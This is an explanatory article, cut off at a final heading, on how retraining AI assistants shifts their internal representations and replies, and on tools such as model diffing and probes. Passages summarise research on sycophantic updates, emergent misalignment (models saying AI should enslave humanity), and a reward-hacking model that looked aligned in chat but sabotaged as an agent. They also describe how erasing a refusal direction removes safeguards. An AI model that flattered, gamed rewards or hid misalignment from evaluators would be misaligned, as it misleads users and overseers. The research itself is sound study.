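# Keeping AI behaviour consistent for users when models are retrained

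## What retraining changes in an AI system and what a user can see of it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to reply to what a person types. Their developers keep training these models while people are using them, and sometimes replace them with newer ones. Retraining means either further training that changes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or replacing the model with a newly trained one. Users mostly keep the same app and habits, and see the change in the replies.

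OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a March update to ChatGPT's most-used model, shows how the old and new versions replied to a request for help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. The old version, GPT-5.2 Instant, offered to explain the physics but declined to help anyone hit a real target at long range. It listed safer kinds of help, gave some textbook formulas and asked whether the question was about a game, a story or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance, and immediately worked an example. It calculated that an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, and more like 200 to 350 metres in practice.

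OpenAI chose the pair of replies to make the update look good. One reply from each version is also weak evidence about either, since the same model can answer the same message differently on a second try. Still, the pair fairly represents what a user sees.

### From message to reply

Before the model runs, the app combines the user's message with the earlier turns of the conversation, standing instructions from the provider (the system prompt) and sometimes notes from past chats. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through many stages of arithmetic, and its weights determine how each stage mixes information from the rest of the text into each list.

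A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that encodes what it has registered. Partway through processing a message, these numbers encode things that no single word in the message states, for instance that the tone is casual or that the request might involve a weapon. Internal perception is what a system registers about its input and its user before it responds, such as topic, mood, age or danger. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, such as adding a warning whenever a request looks dangerous.

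The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The reply r is therefore a random draw from a distribution p(r | u, c; W), where u is the user's message, c is everything else the app adds to the input, and W is the weights.

Retraining changes W, which can shift the representations, the dispositions or both. GPT-5.3 Instant may register less danger in the archery question than its predecessor did, or it may register just as much and answer anyway. The two printed replies are consistent with either explanation. The same ambiguity applies to larger and more serious updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a change to ChatGPT's default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that aimed to recognise signs of distress more reliably and respond to them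 with more care. OpenAI reported a 65 to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards. Because that figure is based on replies, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from registering distress more often and how much from handling it better.

"Perception" has a narrow meaning here. Saying that a model registers a user's distress means that the numbers inside it differ in some regular way between distressed and calm messages, and that the difference can affect the reply. A smoke alarm registers smoke in a similar sense. Such differences don't settle whether the model has any conscious experience.

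What a model detects internally can also differ from what it reports about itself. If a user asks whether the assistant noticed that they were upset, the model generates its answer token by token like any other reply, and training has shaped how it talks about itself, so the answer can be wrong. Retraining could considerably change how a model describes itself without changing what it detects, or the reverse.

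### How providers train models, and why they do it again

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This gives the model its grasp of language and much of its factual knowledge. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and scores for the model's own replies. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes how OpenAI uses this method to train models to write out a long chain of thought, try different approaches and catch their own mistakes before they answer.

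A provider can redo post-training without rebuilding the model from scratch, and small choices at this stage can have large effects on behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its earlier models, because it flattered users. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recounts the company's explanation that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as the thumbs-up button. On that account, the flattery was a by-product of training the model towards replies that users rated highly on the spot.

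Providers retrain anyway to improve a model's accuracy and manner, lower its cost, and avoid the work of maintaining old models. On an internal test in fields such as medicine and law, OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated (stated false things) 26.8% less than earlier models when it could search the web. OpenAI also conceded that the old version could come across as overbearing. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.1 Terra. E mai ieftin, dar și mai slab* (Arvinte, 2026) reports that the average cost of completing a task fell from $1.40 to $0.40 with GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October 2026 at lower prices than the generation before it. OpenAI retires old models because they take effort to maintain, according to its *What to expect when models change*.

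An update aimed at one of these goals can interfere with another. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to make it briefer and less flattering. The average reply on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, and that its length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

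Three weeks earlier, the move to GPT-6 had made replies longer. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reports that Luna's average reply on a related test, HealthBench Professional, grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. The two tests differ, so the lengths are not exactly comparable, but a free user with health questions probably saw replies get longer and then shorter within a month.

### The layers of a deployed system

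The answers a user gets depend on more than the model's weights. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes providers make after release into model, system and surface layers.

The model layer holds the weights, which post-training and distillation both change. In distillation, a provider trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the output of another. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs faster and more cheaply. It need not involve training, so a user can get a slightly different model without any retraining. For example, the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

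The system layer is everything a provider adds around the weights, including the system prompt and safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages or replies and can block them. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own developer service does not, so the same model behaves differently depending on who hosts it.

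A router selects the model that answers each message. The Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* explains that paying ChatGPT users normally talk to a different model from free users, but drop to a fallback model once they use up their quota of GPT-6 messages. Their next reply then comes from different weights, even though nothing has been retrained.

The reasoning budget, or how much reasoning a model does before it answers, is another setting in this layer. Until August 2026, paying users got quick replies and longer reasoning from two different models. GPT-5.6 Sol then began handling both, with a slider for effort, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users, adds new safeguards* (2026). OpenAI wanted switching from a quick answer to a longer one to feel like the same model taking more time.

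Memory, the store of past chats and saved facts that the app can add to the input, also differs between users. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), replies on the free plan draw on a reduced set of past chats. Memory may also explain an example in the GPT-5.3 announcement, in which a user asked why they could not find love in San Francisco. The old version began by reassuring the user that they were not broken. The new version skipped that opening and later remarked that the user was about to move to New York. The user's message, as printed, does not mention New York, so either the detail came from stored context or the model made it up. If it came from stored context, part of the difference between the two replies may not be due to retraining.

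The surface layer is what a person uses to reach the system, such as a chat app, a coding tool or an API (the connection through which developers' programs call a model). The same name can refer to different models on different surfaces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that the Chat tab moved to GPT-6 in October, while the models in Work and Codex again did not change.

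TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* compares replies to "How are you?" in Work and Chat modes. The Work reply was a polite line, and the Chat reply was a joke about Mondays with a smiley. The replies differ in manner, and neither is evidence of how anything inside the system feels.

### What the reply gives away

The user sees only their message, u, and the reply, r. A change in r can come from the weights, the added context, a filter applied afterwards or random sampling, and the user can't tell which from the reply alone.

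Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ran into this in the spring of 2026, when many complained that Claude had become worse. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, went through 6,852 of its session files and found a shift from researching a problem first to editing code first, as InfoQ (2026) reports. A reasonable person might have blamed a retrained model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

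- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It went back on 7 April.
- From 26 March a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour. Claude carried on without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
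- On 16 April a new line in the system prompt capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader round of testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Writing from outside Anthropic, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison also concluded that the models themselves were not to blame (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). Anthropic shipped the word limit alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code that day got new weights and new instructions together. Even with the code and its own test results, much more evidence than an ordinary user has, the company found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and it took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug.

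Outside researchers also struggle to tell why a model's answer has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) list new weights, new safety policies, changes in the serving system and randomness as possible causes. In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change. They may be right, but chance could also explain the result, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

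A model can change while the name on the user's screen stays the same. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without changing the name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to developers as "chat-latest", Neowin reports, a name that at least indicates that the model will change. Developers can often ask for a particular snapshot, but people who use the apps cannot find out which one they have, since none of the seven chatbot providers in Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard discloses it.

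### Three things a user may want kept

Some users want an assistant to keep correctly answering questions it already got right, such as one about a drug interaction or a tax rule. A developer whose program expects replies in a strict format wants that format to stay the same.

Others want the assistant to keep its familiar character, meaning the manner, values and judgement they recognise. The person quoted in TechRadar's headline, who was among the first to get a version of ChatGPT that merges Chat with Work, complained that a standard assistant had replaced the one they knew. OpenAI acknowledges that people grow used to a model's style and that losing it can hurt, especially if the model had helped them through stressful times.

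A user may also want to know which part of the system changed, when, and with what effect. They could then recheck old answers or adjust a prompt, even if they disliked the update.

A provider can tell users what changed without keeping the model's answers accurate or its manner consistent. The Luna update of 29 October came with a date and a published account of its higher error rates, so free users could find out what had changed, but the answers were less accurate and the manner was different. A provider can also improve the answers by fixing a bug without announcing it, and users then have to guess why the answers improved.

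## How retraining alters what a model picks up from its input

Retraining can change what a model picks up from an identical message. A user who describes a bad week at work may get a gentle reply before an update and a list of productivity tips after it, possibly because the numbers inside the model that used to mark the message as distressed no longer do so clearly enough.

### Directions, and how later stages read them

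A model computes a list of numbers for each token, which researchers picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each property a model detects has its own direction in that space. For example, the further the arrow extends in the direction for distress, the more strongly the model has detected distress. A later stage of the model can measure the property by taking a weighted sum of the numbers.

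A made-up model with only two numbers per message shows how retraining can upset this. Call the two numbers h and the reading weights w. The distress score is w·h, and the model answers with care if the score is at least 0.60. Before retraining, w is (0.6, 0.8) and a certain message gives h = (0.5, 0.4):

w·h = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62

After retraining, the same message gives h′ = (0.6, 0.25):

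w·h′ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.56

The score is now below the threshold, so the user gets an ordinary reply. Neither w nor the threshold has changed. The arrow is roughly the same length (0.65 against 0.64) but has turned about 16 degrees away from the direction of w.

If retraining had instead left h unchanged and raised the threshold to 0.65, the user would have got the same ordinary reply. But this would have been a change of disposition, because the model would have registered as much distress as before and responded to it differently.

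Real models represent each token with thousands of numbers, and a score like this usually makes some next tokens more probable instead of switching a whole reply on or off. Models also represent more properties than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for these properties therefore overlap, so changing one can affect others.

Refusal is a well-studied real case. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Researchers find this direction by averaging the model's internal numbers over harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Erasing the direction stops the model from refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

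### Why the numbers move

A model uses the same weights to process messages about distress and questions about tax law, so an adjustment that improves its answers about tax can also change what it computes from a message about sleepless nights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* reports that most of the fine-tuning methods tested made models considerably worse at recognising concepts from other tasks, a strong version of this side effect that it calls concept forgetting.

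Retraining can disturb some of a model's representations more than others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), training a model on new facts moved its representations of entities held out of the training. Those entities also moved relative to one another rather than shifting together. The paper interprets this as local interference and cites image-style classification networks in which forgetting was worst among classes with similar meanings. If large assistants behave the same way, an update about one group of medicines could cause new mistakes about related medicines without affecting answers about cooking.

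New training data can also lack something the old data had. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) describes a model that already followed instructions well and was then fine-tuned only on question-and-answer pairs. Its behaviour moved steadily away from the original and its reasoning got steadily worse. A provider that adds thousands of short, brisk exchanges to its training data could similarly weaken whatever the model had learned from longer and more personal ones.

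Changed rewards are a third cause. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens internal features as it pushes a model towards high-scoring replies. A feature, here, is a direction that stands for something recognisable, such as politeness or Python code. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures the change in a feature f by averaging its activation over the same N examples before and after training:

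Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

Here ā_f(0) is the average at the start and ā_f(T) is the average at the last training step. Training amplified the feature if Δ_f is positive and suppressed it if Δ_f is negative. The method also checks whether the feature rises and falls with the reward, and whether it responds to the content of a problem or only to layout, such as line breaks. Without that last check, a researcher could mistake a new formatting habit for a new way of understanding the question.

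Even if the data and the rewards stayed the same, retraining could produce a different network, because many networks fit the same data. In the made-up model, suppose every training message gave two equal numbers, (x, x). Reading weights of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would both score such a message at 1.4x, so the training data wouldn't favour either set. But on the message that gives (0.6, 0.25), the first set scores 0.56 and the second scores 0.63, and only the second leads to a careful reply. The random starting values and the order of the examples can affect which set training produces.

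*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) illustrates how large such chance differences can be. It compares two fine-tunings of one model on the same data with different random seeds. Fine-tuning moved an internal reading by about 72 units, and the two resulting models differed by about 15 units on that reading.

Keeping the weights close to their old values does not guarantee consistency either. According to *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, two fine-tuning runs can move the weights equally far but differ greatly in how well the model generalises afterwards.

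A feature's direction can also change while its meaning stays the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed features through training and found that their directions kept shifting after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late. This is harmless as long as the weights that read a feature rotate with it. If retraining applied the same rotation Q to every vector h and every set of reading weights w, the scores would not change, since (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The user in the example got a different reply because h moved and w did not.

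### What a system infers about its user

The same geometry applies to things a user never states, such as their age, education or mood. To test whether a model registers a user's education, a researcher can collect messages from people whose education is known, record the model's internal numbers for each message, and fit a set of weights, called a probe, that separates the messages by education level. If the probe also works on people outside the original sample, the model's internal numbers carry information about education.

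*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, traces probes back to studies of grammar and sentence length. It also cautions against concluding too much from the presence of information in a model. A model may carry a clear signal that someone writes like a teenager and never use it. To test whether the model uses the signal, a researcher has to change it and see whether the replies change, as in the refusal experiments.

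Retraining makes probes harder to interpret. In the retrained example model, an old probe with weights of (0.6, 0.8) would give the message a lower distress score, while a new probe with weights of (0.8, 0.6) would still score it above 0.60. A lower score on the old probe therefore doesn't establish that the new model picks up less distress. To test that, a researcher would have to fit a new probe to the new model and compare how well each probe separates distressed messages from calm ones.

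ChatGPT also has detectors outside the model that writes the replies, and these can affect users directly. One estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it uses the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI says it continuously refines the prediction model and applies the safer settings when it is not confident about someone's age.

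An updated age prediction can move an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave a date of birth when signing up. The teen version restricts gore and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things, so the assistant could stop continuing a romantic role-play story halfway through. The user can't tell whether this happened because the predictor was retrained or because they had begun asking about homework late in the afternoon, though either might be the cause.

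OpenAI tells users when age prediction has restricted their account, but a user whose distress score falls from 0.62 to 0.56 gets no such notice. By email and in the app, OpenAI invites the restricted users to verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document. Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

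ChatGPT's router relies on another detector. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said in a statement quoted by Willison that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The technology site The Decoder noted that Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers more than acute distress.

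Retraining a detector like this could change the replies a user gets without changing either model that writes them. A message that used to score just below the threshold would score just above it, and the other model would answer. Because routing happens message by message, a conversation near the threshold could switch back and forth between two ways of responding.

Under the September announcement, parents would also get an alert when the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. A change in the detector would therefore affect parents, who are outside the conversation and have no way to know if the system fails to send an alert.

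In October 2025, OpenAI also changed the default model's own sensitivity to distress by retraining it, in the update described earlier. A user who found ChatGPT more careful that autumn could have been noticing the effects of the router, the retrained model or both.

### Comparing two versions from the inside

Model diffing compares the representations of two models to find what changed between them. In the simplest version, researchers give the old and new models the same text, record their internal numbers h and h′ at the same layer (one stage of each model's arithmetic), and compute the difference δ = h′ − h.

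In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the activation difference δ over 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the finetuning, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering.

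The researchers tested 33 models, each with narrow training. Some had learned false facts about topics such as baking cakes, some gave risky financial advice, and some played a game in which they hid a secret word. One had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For that model, the difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply was mostly about cats.

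To check that they were not reading too much into such results, Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the translated words and steered replies obtained by subtraction, and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent, which was also allowed five exchanges with the models, found at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

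However, subtraction gives only the combined difference between the two models, without identifying the features involved. It also requires the two models' numbers to correspond to each other. A successor with a different design may have a list of numbers of a different length, which would make subtraction impossible.

A crosscoder gets round this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set out the standard procedure, which runs as follows:

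1. Run the same text through both models and record h from the old one and h′ from the new one.
2. Multiply each by its own encoder, a table of learned weights, to get a score for every feature in the dictionary, and average the two sets of scores: u = ½(Eh + E′h′).
3. Keep only the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Call the result z. Because few features can be active at once, each tends to settle on something specific.
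4. Rebuild both models' numbers from the same z, with a separate decoder for each model: Dz should come out close to h, and D′z close to h′.
5. Adjust all the encoders and decoders to make the total error as small as possible.

The error to minimise, summed over all the text, is:

L = Σ ( ‖h − Dz‖² + ‖h′ − D′z‖² )

After training, each feature i has one decoder arrow for the old model, dᵢ, and one for the new model, dᵢ′. Their lengths show how much each model uses the feature:

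Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ′‖ / ( ‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖ )

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. If the old arrow has length 0.1 and the new one 0.9, Rᵢ is 0.9, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the new model.

The formula for L also explains why crosscoders can miss features a user would care about. A feature that is active in most text reduces the error a lot, while one that is active only when someone mentions self-harm barely reduces it, so common features fill the few places in z. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a second error term, ‖(h′ − h) − (D′ − D)z‖², which measures how poorly the dictionary accounts for the difference between the models, and they let only non-shared features contribute to it. On ten narrowly trained test models, their version found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers turned them up or down, and it did about as well as the subtraction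 method.

### Features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with the pull towards shared features differently. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model and disconnected that part from the other model. This let them compare models from different developers, which is closer to what happens when a provider replaces a model with a newly designed successor.

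The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They confirmed that these features affected behaviour by steering them, which let them switch Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics on and off, make Llama assert American superiority, and toggle gpt-oss-20b's copyright refusals.

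Nobody had set the crosscoder to search for politics or copyright. This is the method's main attraction for a provider, because ordinary tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update before release, but this is a guess, because they did not have the two versions to compare.

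On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, the design with reserved sections recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it generally also raised more false alarms. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety checks, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily. A provider that wanted to tell its users what had changed would need to remove the false alarms first.

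### New features or old ones used differently

Much of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly a model's existing features become active. Galichin and colleagues tested this on six open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. For each, they used the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the chat model its developer had made from it.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each base model, then applied it to the corresponding chat model. A sparse autoencoder is the single-model relative of a crosscoder and rebuilds one model's activations from a few active features. The share of variation it failed to explain rose by only about 7 to 8%. Most of that rise came from switching to chat text, and the change of model added 2 to 3%. If chat training had created mostly new features, the base model's autoencoder should have done badly.

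The old dictionary might have worked only because the two models' activations were nearly the same. To check this, the researchers looked at the tokens where the activations had clearly diverged, roughly 13 to 17% of the total. The dictionary still captured much of what was distinctive about the chat model on these tokens, but the two models shared only 10 to 50% of their active features, so chat training had kept the dictionary's features and changed which ones were active.

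Their refusal experiment connects this to behaviour. In each of the chat and base versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 dictionary features that responded most selectively to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it caused refusals of about half of harmless requests. The direction built from the base model's features had much less effect. Removing it cut the share of safe replies only to about 70%, and adding it caused refusals of less than 5% of harmless requests.

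This is good evidence that chat training repurposed existing features for refusals, but it doesn't rule out new ones. A dictionary learned from the base model cannot include features the base model lacks, and the 64 chat features reproduced the refusal direction only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 (1 would be a perfect match). Galichin and colleagues also cite crosscoder studies that found tool-use and apology features specific to fine-tuned models.

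Other comparisons had similar results. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), adapting a language model to handle images substantially changed only about 5% of its features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning for reasoning reused shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had. Developers who search only for new features would miss this suppression, which a user could experience as the assistant no longer picking up on something.

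Fine-tuning a model therefore affects users differently from replacing it. A fine-tuned assistant probably keeps most of its features, though some become weaker or stronger. A newly trained successor may have features that the old model never had, just as Qwen and Llama each have features that the other lacks.

### How far to trust a diff

Diffing works best after narrow training, which is unlike the retraining most users encounter. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training also weakened its traces, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the training. They attribute the traces to a model learning to keep its single training subject constantly active, whatever text it is given. A routine update to a commercial assistant covers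 many subjects, so its traces are likely to be fainter and more scattered.

Some apparent differences between models may come from the tool used to compare them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an artificial test in which researchers knew which features two models shared. The test found an apparent gap between shared and exclusive features when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true factors, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Steering tests matter so much because researchers don't have a list of the true features in real models to check against.

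It is also unclear how often a developer needs to examine a model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a sparse-autoencoder method with a simpler one, in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. The two performed about equally well, and the simpler method usually described the differences at a more general level. Outsiders can also use the simpler method, whereas diffing representations requires access to a model's internals. Kaplan notes that neither outside evaluators of closed models nor API customers have this access.

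### How a narrow change spreads

Because features are shared, training on one narrow subject can alter replies on many others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training gives a model broadly harmful tendencies. In an experiment that Kaplan summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, with no other instruction. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The effect was small when the training data presented the same code as serving an educational purpose. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and what it implied about whoever would write it seems to have mattered.

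Rates of misaligned answers vary widely between models. Dickson repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models in 2025 and, by Kaplan's account, found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% for the same models without that training. The rate rose about ten times, but most users would never notice it at that level. It doubled when questions asked for answers in a structured data format, so developers whose programs rely on such formats would have been more exposed than people chatting.

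In the original study, training on insecure code had relatively little effect on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. But Nghiem and colleagues later made Qwen 2.5 7B misaligned by training it on bad medical advice, so its robustness depended on the subject of the training. A provider that finds a model robust against one kind of narrow data can't assume that the next kind will be harmless.

One explanation is that training on the insecure code strengthens a general feature for bad behaviour, which then affects replies on every subject. Wang and colleagues, cited by Galichin and colleagues, found that base models already contain features for a "misaligned persona" and that fine-tuning on harmful content amplified them. Developers can watch for such shifts during training by using persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as flattery.

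If the explanation is right, removing the training examples closest to harmful features should reduce misalignment. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test of this on Gemma 2 2B with a mixture of secure and insecure code. Dropping the half of the data nearest to toxic features cut misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. Dropping a random half helped less, and using a language model to pick out the bad examples worked about as well as using the features. The result fits the explanation, although about two thirds of the misaligned outputs remained.

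Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2024. More recently, Nghiem and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on benign instructions made models more prone to flatter their users, and Kaplan found that fine-tuning even on correct medical advice made a Llama model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A clinic that fine-tunes an assistant on its own accurate leaflets could therefore make it easier to misuse.

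Most of these experiments used small open models and data about a single subject. Minder and colleagues warn that this kind of training is a poor stand-in for a provider's broader updates. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to commercial practice by studying a model that had learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments. The model became misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers in chat tests look aligned again, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. Someone who used the model only for conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

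## When an internal change reaches the user and when it stays hidden

Two versions of a model can differ in every internal number and still give the same replies. They can also give the same replies in a test but behave differently once someone changes a setting. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, distinguishes representational similarity, which is how alike two models' internal activity is, from functional similarity, which is how alike their outputs are. Users see only the outputs, so functional similarity is the only kind they encounter.

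### How replies can stay the same when the numbers do not

In the made-up model, a message gave h = (0.5, 0.4), the reading weights were w = (0.6, 0.8), and the distress score was 0.62. Suppose retraining turns both arrows a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Then h becomes (−0.4, 0.5) and w becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and the score is:

(−0.8) × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62

This works for any rotation. Write the rotation as a matrix R, with transpose Rᵀ. The transpose undoes the rotation, so RᵀR is the identity matrix I, which leaves every arrow where it is. Therefore:

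(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = wᵀh = w·h

With one rotation applied throughout, no reply changes.

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves a version of this for whole transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The difficulty is normalisation, a step between stages that rescales each list of numbers. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the list by the typical size of its numbers. Rotation doesn't change that size, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. An older form, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer cancels. According to *ARO* (2026), the numbers that first represent each token, every layer and the final stage that produces next-token probabilities must also all share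 the same rotation.

Ordinary training may produce rotations like this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation, whether they were trained separately or saved at different points in one training run. The evidence comes from very small models, the largest of them Pythia-70m. A provider also retrains an assistant to change its behaviour, so rotation can explain only part of the difference between two commercial versions.

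Later weights can also compensate for a change that isn't a rotation. When retraining moved h to (0.6, 0.25), the score fell to 0.56, below the threshold of 0.60. If retraining also changes w to (0.7, 0.8), the score recovers:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62

But this repair works only for that message. Another message might give (0.8, 0.1) both before and after retraining. The old weights score it at 0.56 and the new ones at 0.64, so a user with a routine question now gets a reply meant for someone in distress. The repair works for every message only if retraining transforms all the arrows in the same reversible way and applies the matching inverse to the weights.

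In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examined how much a network's internal representation can change without affecting its output. Their simplest networks have two layers and compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the internal representation but not the output, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. To show that similar changes are possible in more realistic networks, they altered a network that recognised handwritten digits so that its internal activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

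In another test, researchers gradually changed a network's weights without changing its output. A probe they had fitted at the start soon failed.

Replies can also change while an internal reading stays the same, because retraining can alter only the later weights. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports something close to this in models that had become less safe after training to reason at length. Of the harmful replies that came with extended thinking, 67% had reasoning that explicitly mentioned safety or ethics. Based on this and its probe results, the paper calls the problem "a decision failure, not a perception failure", meaning that the models registered the danger but still answered.

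### Tracking traits during training

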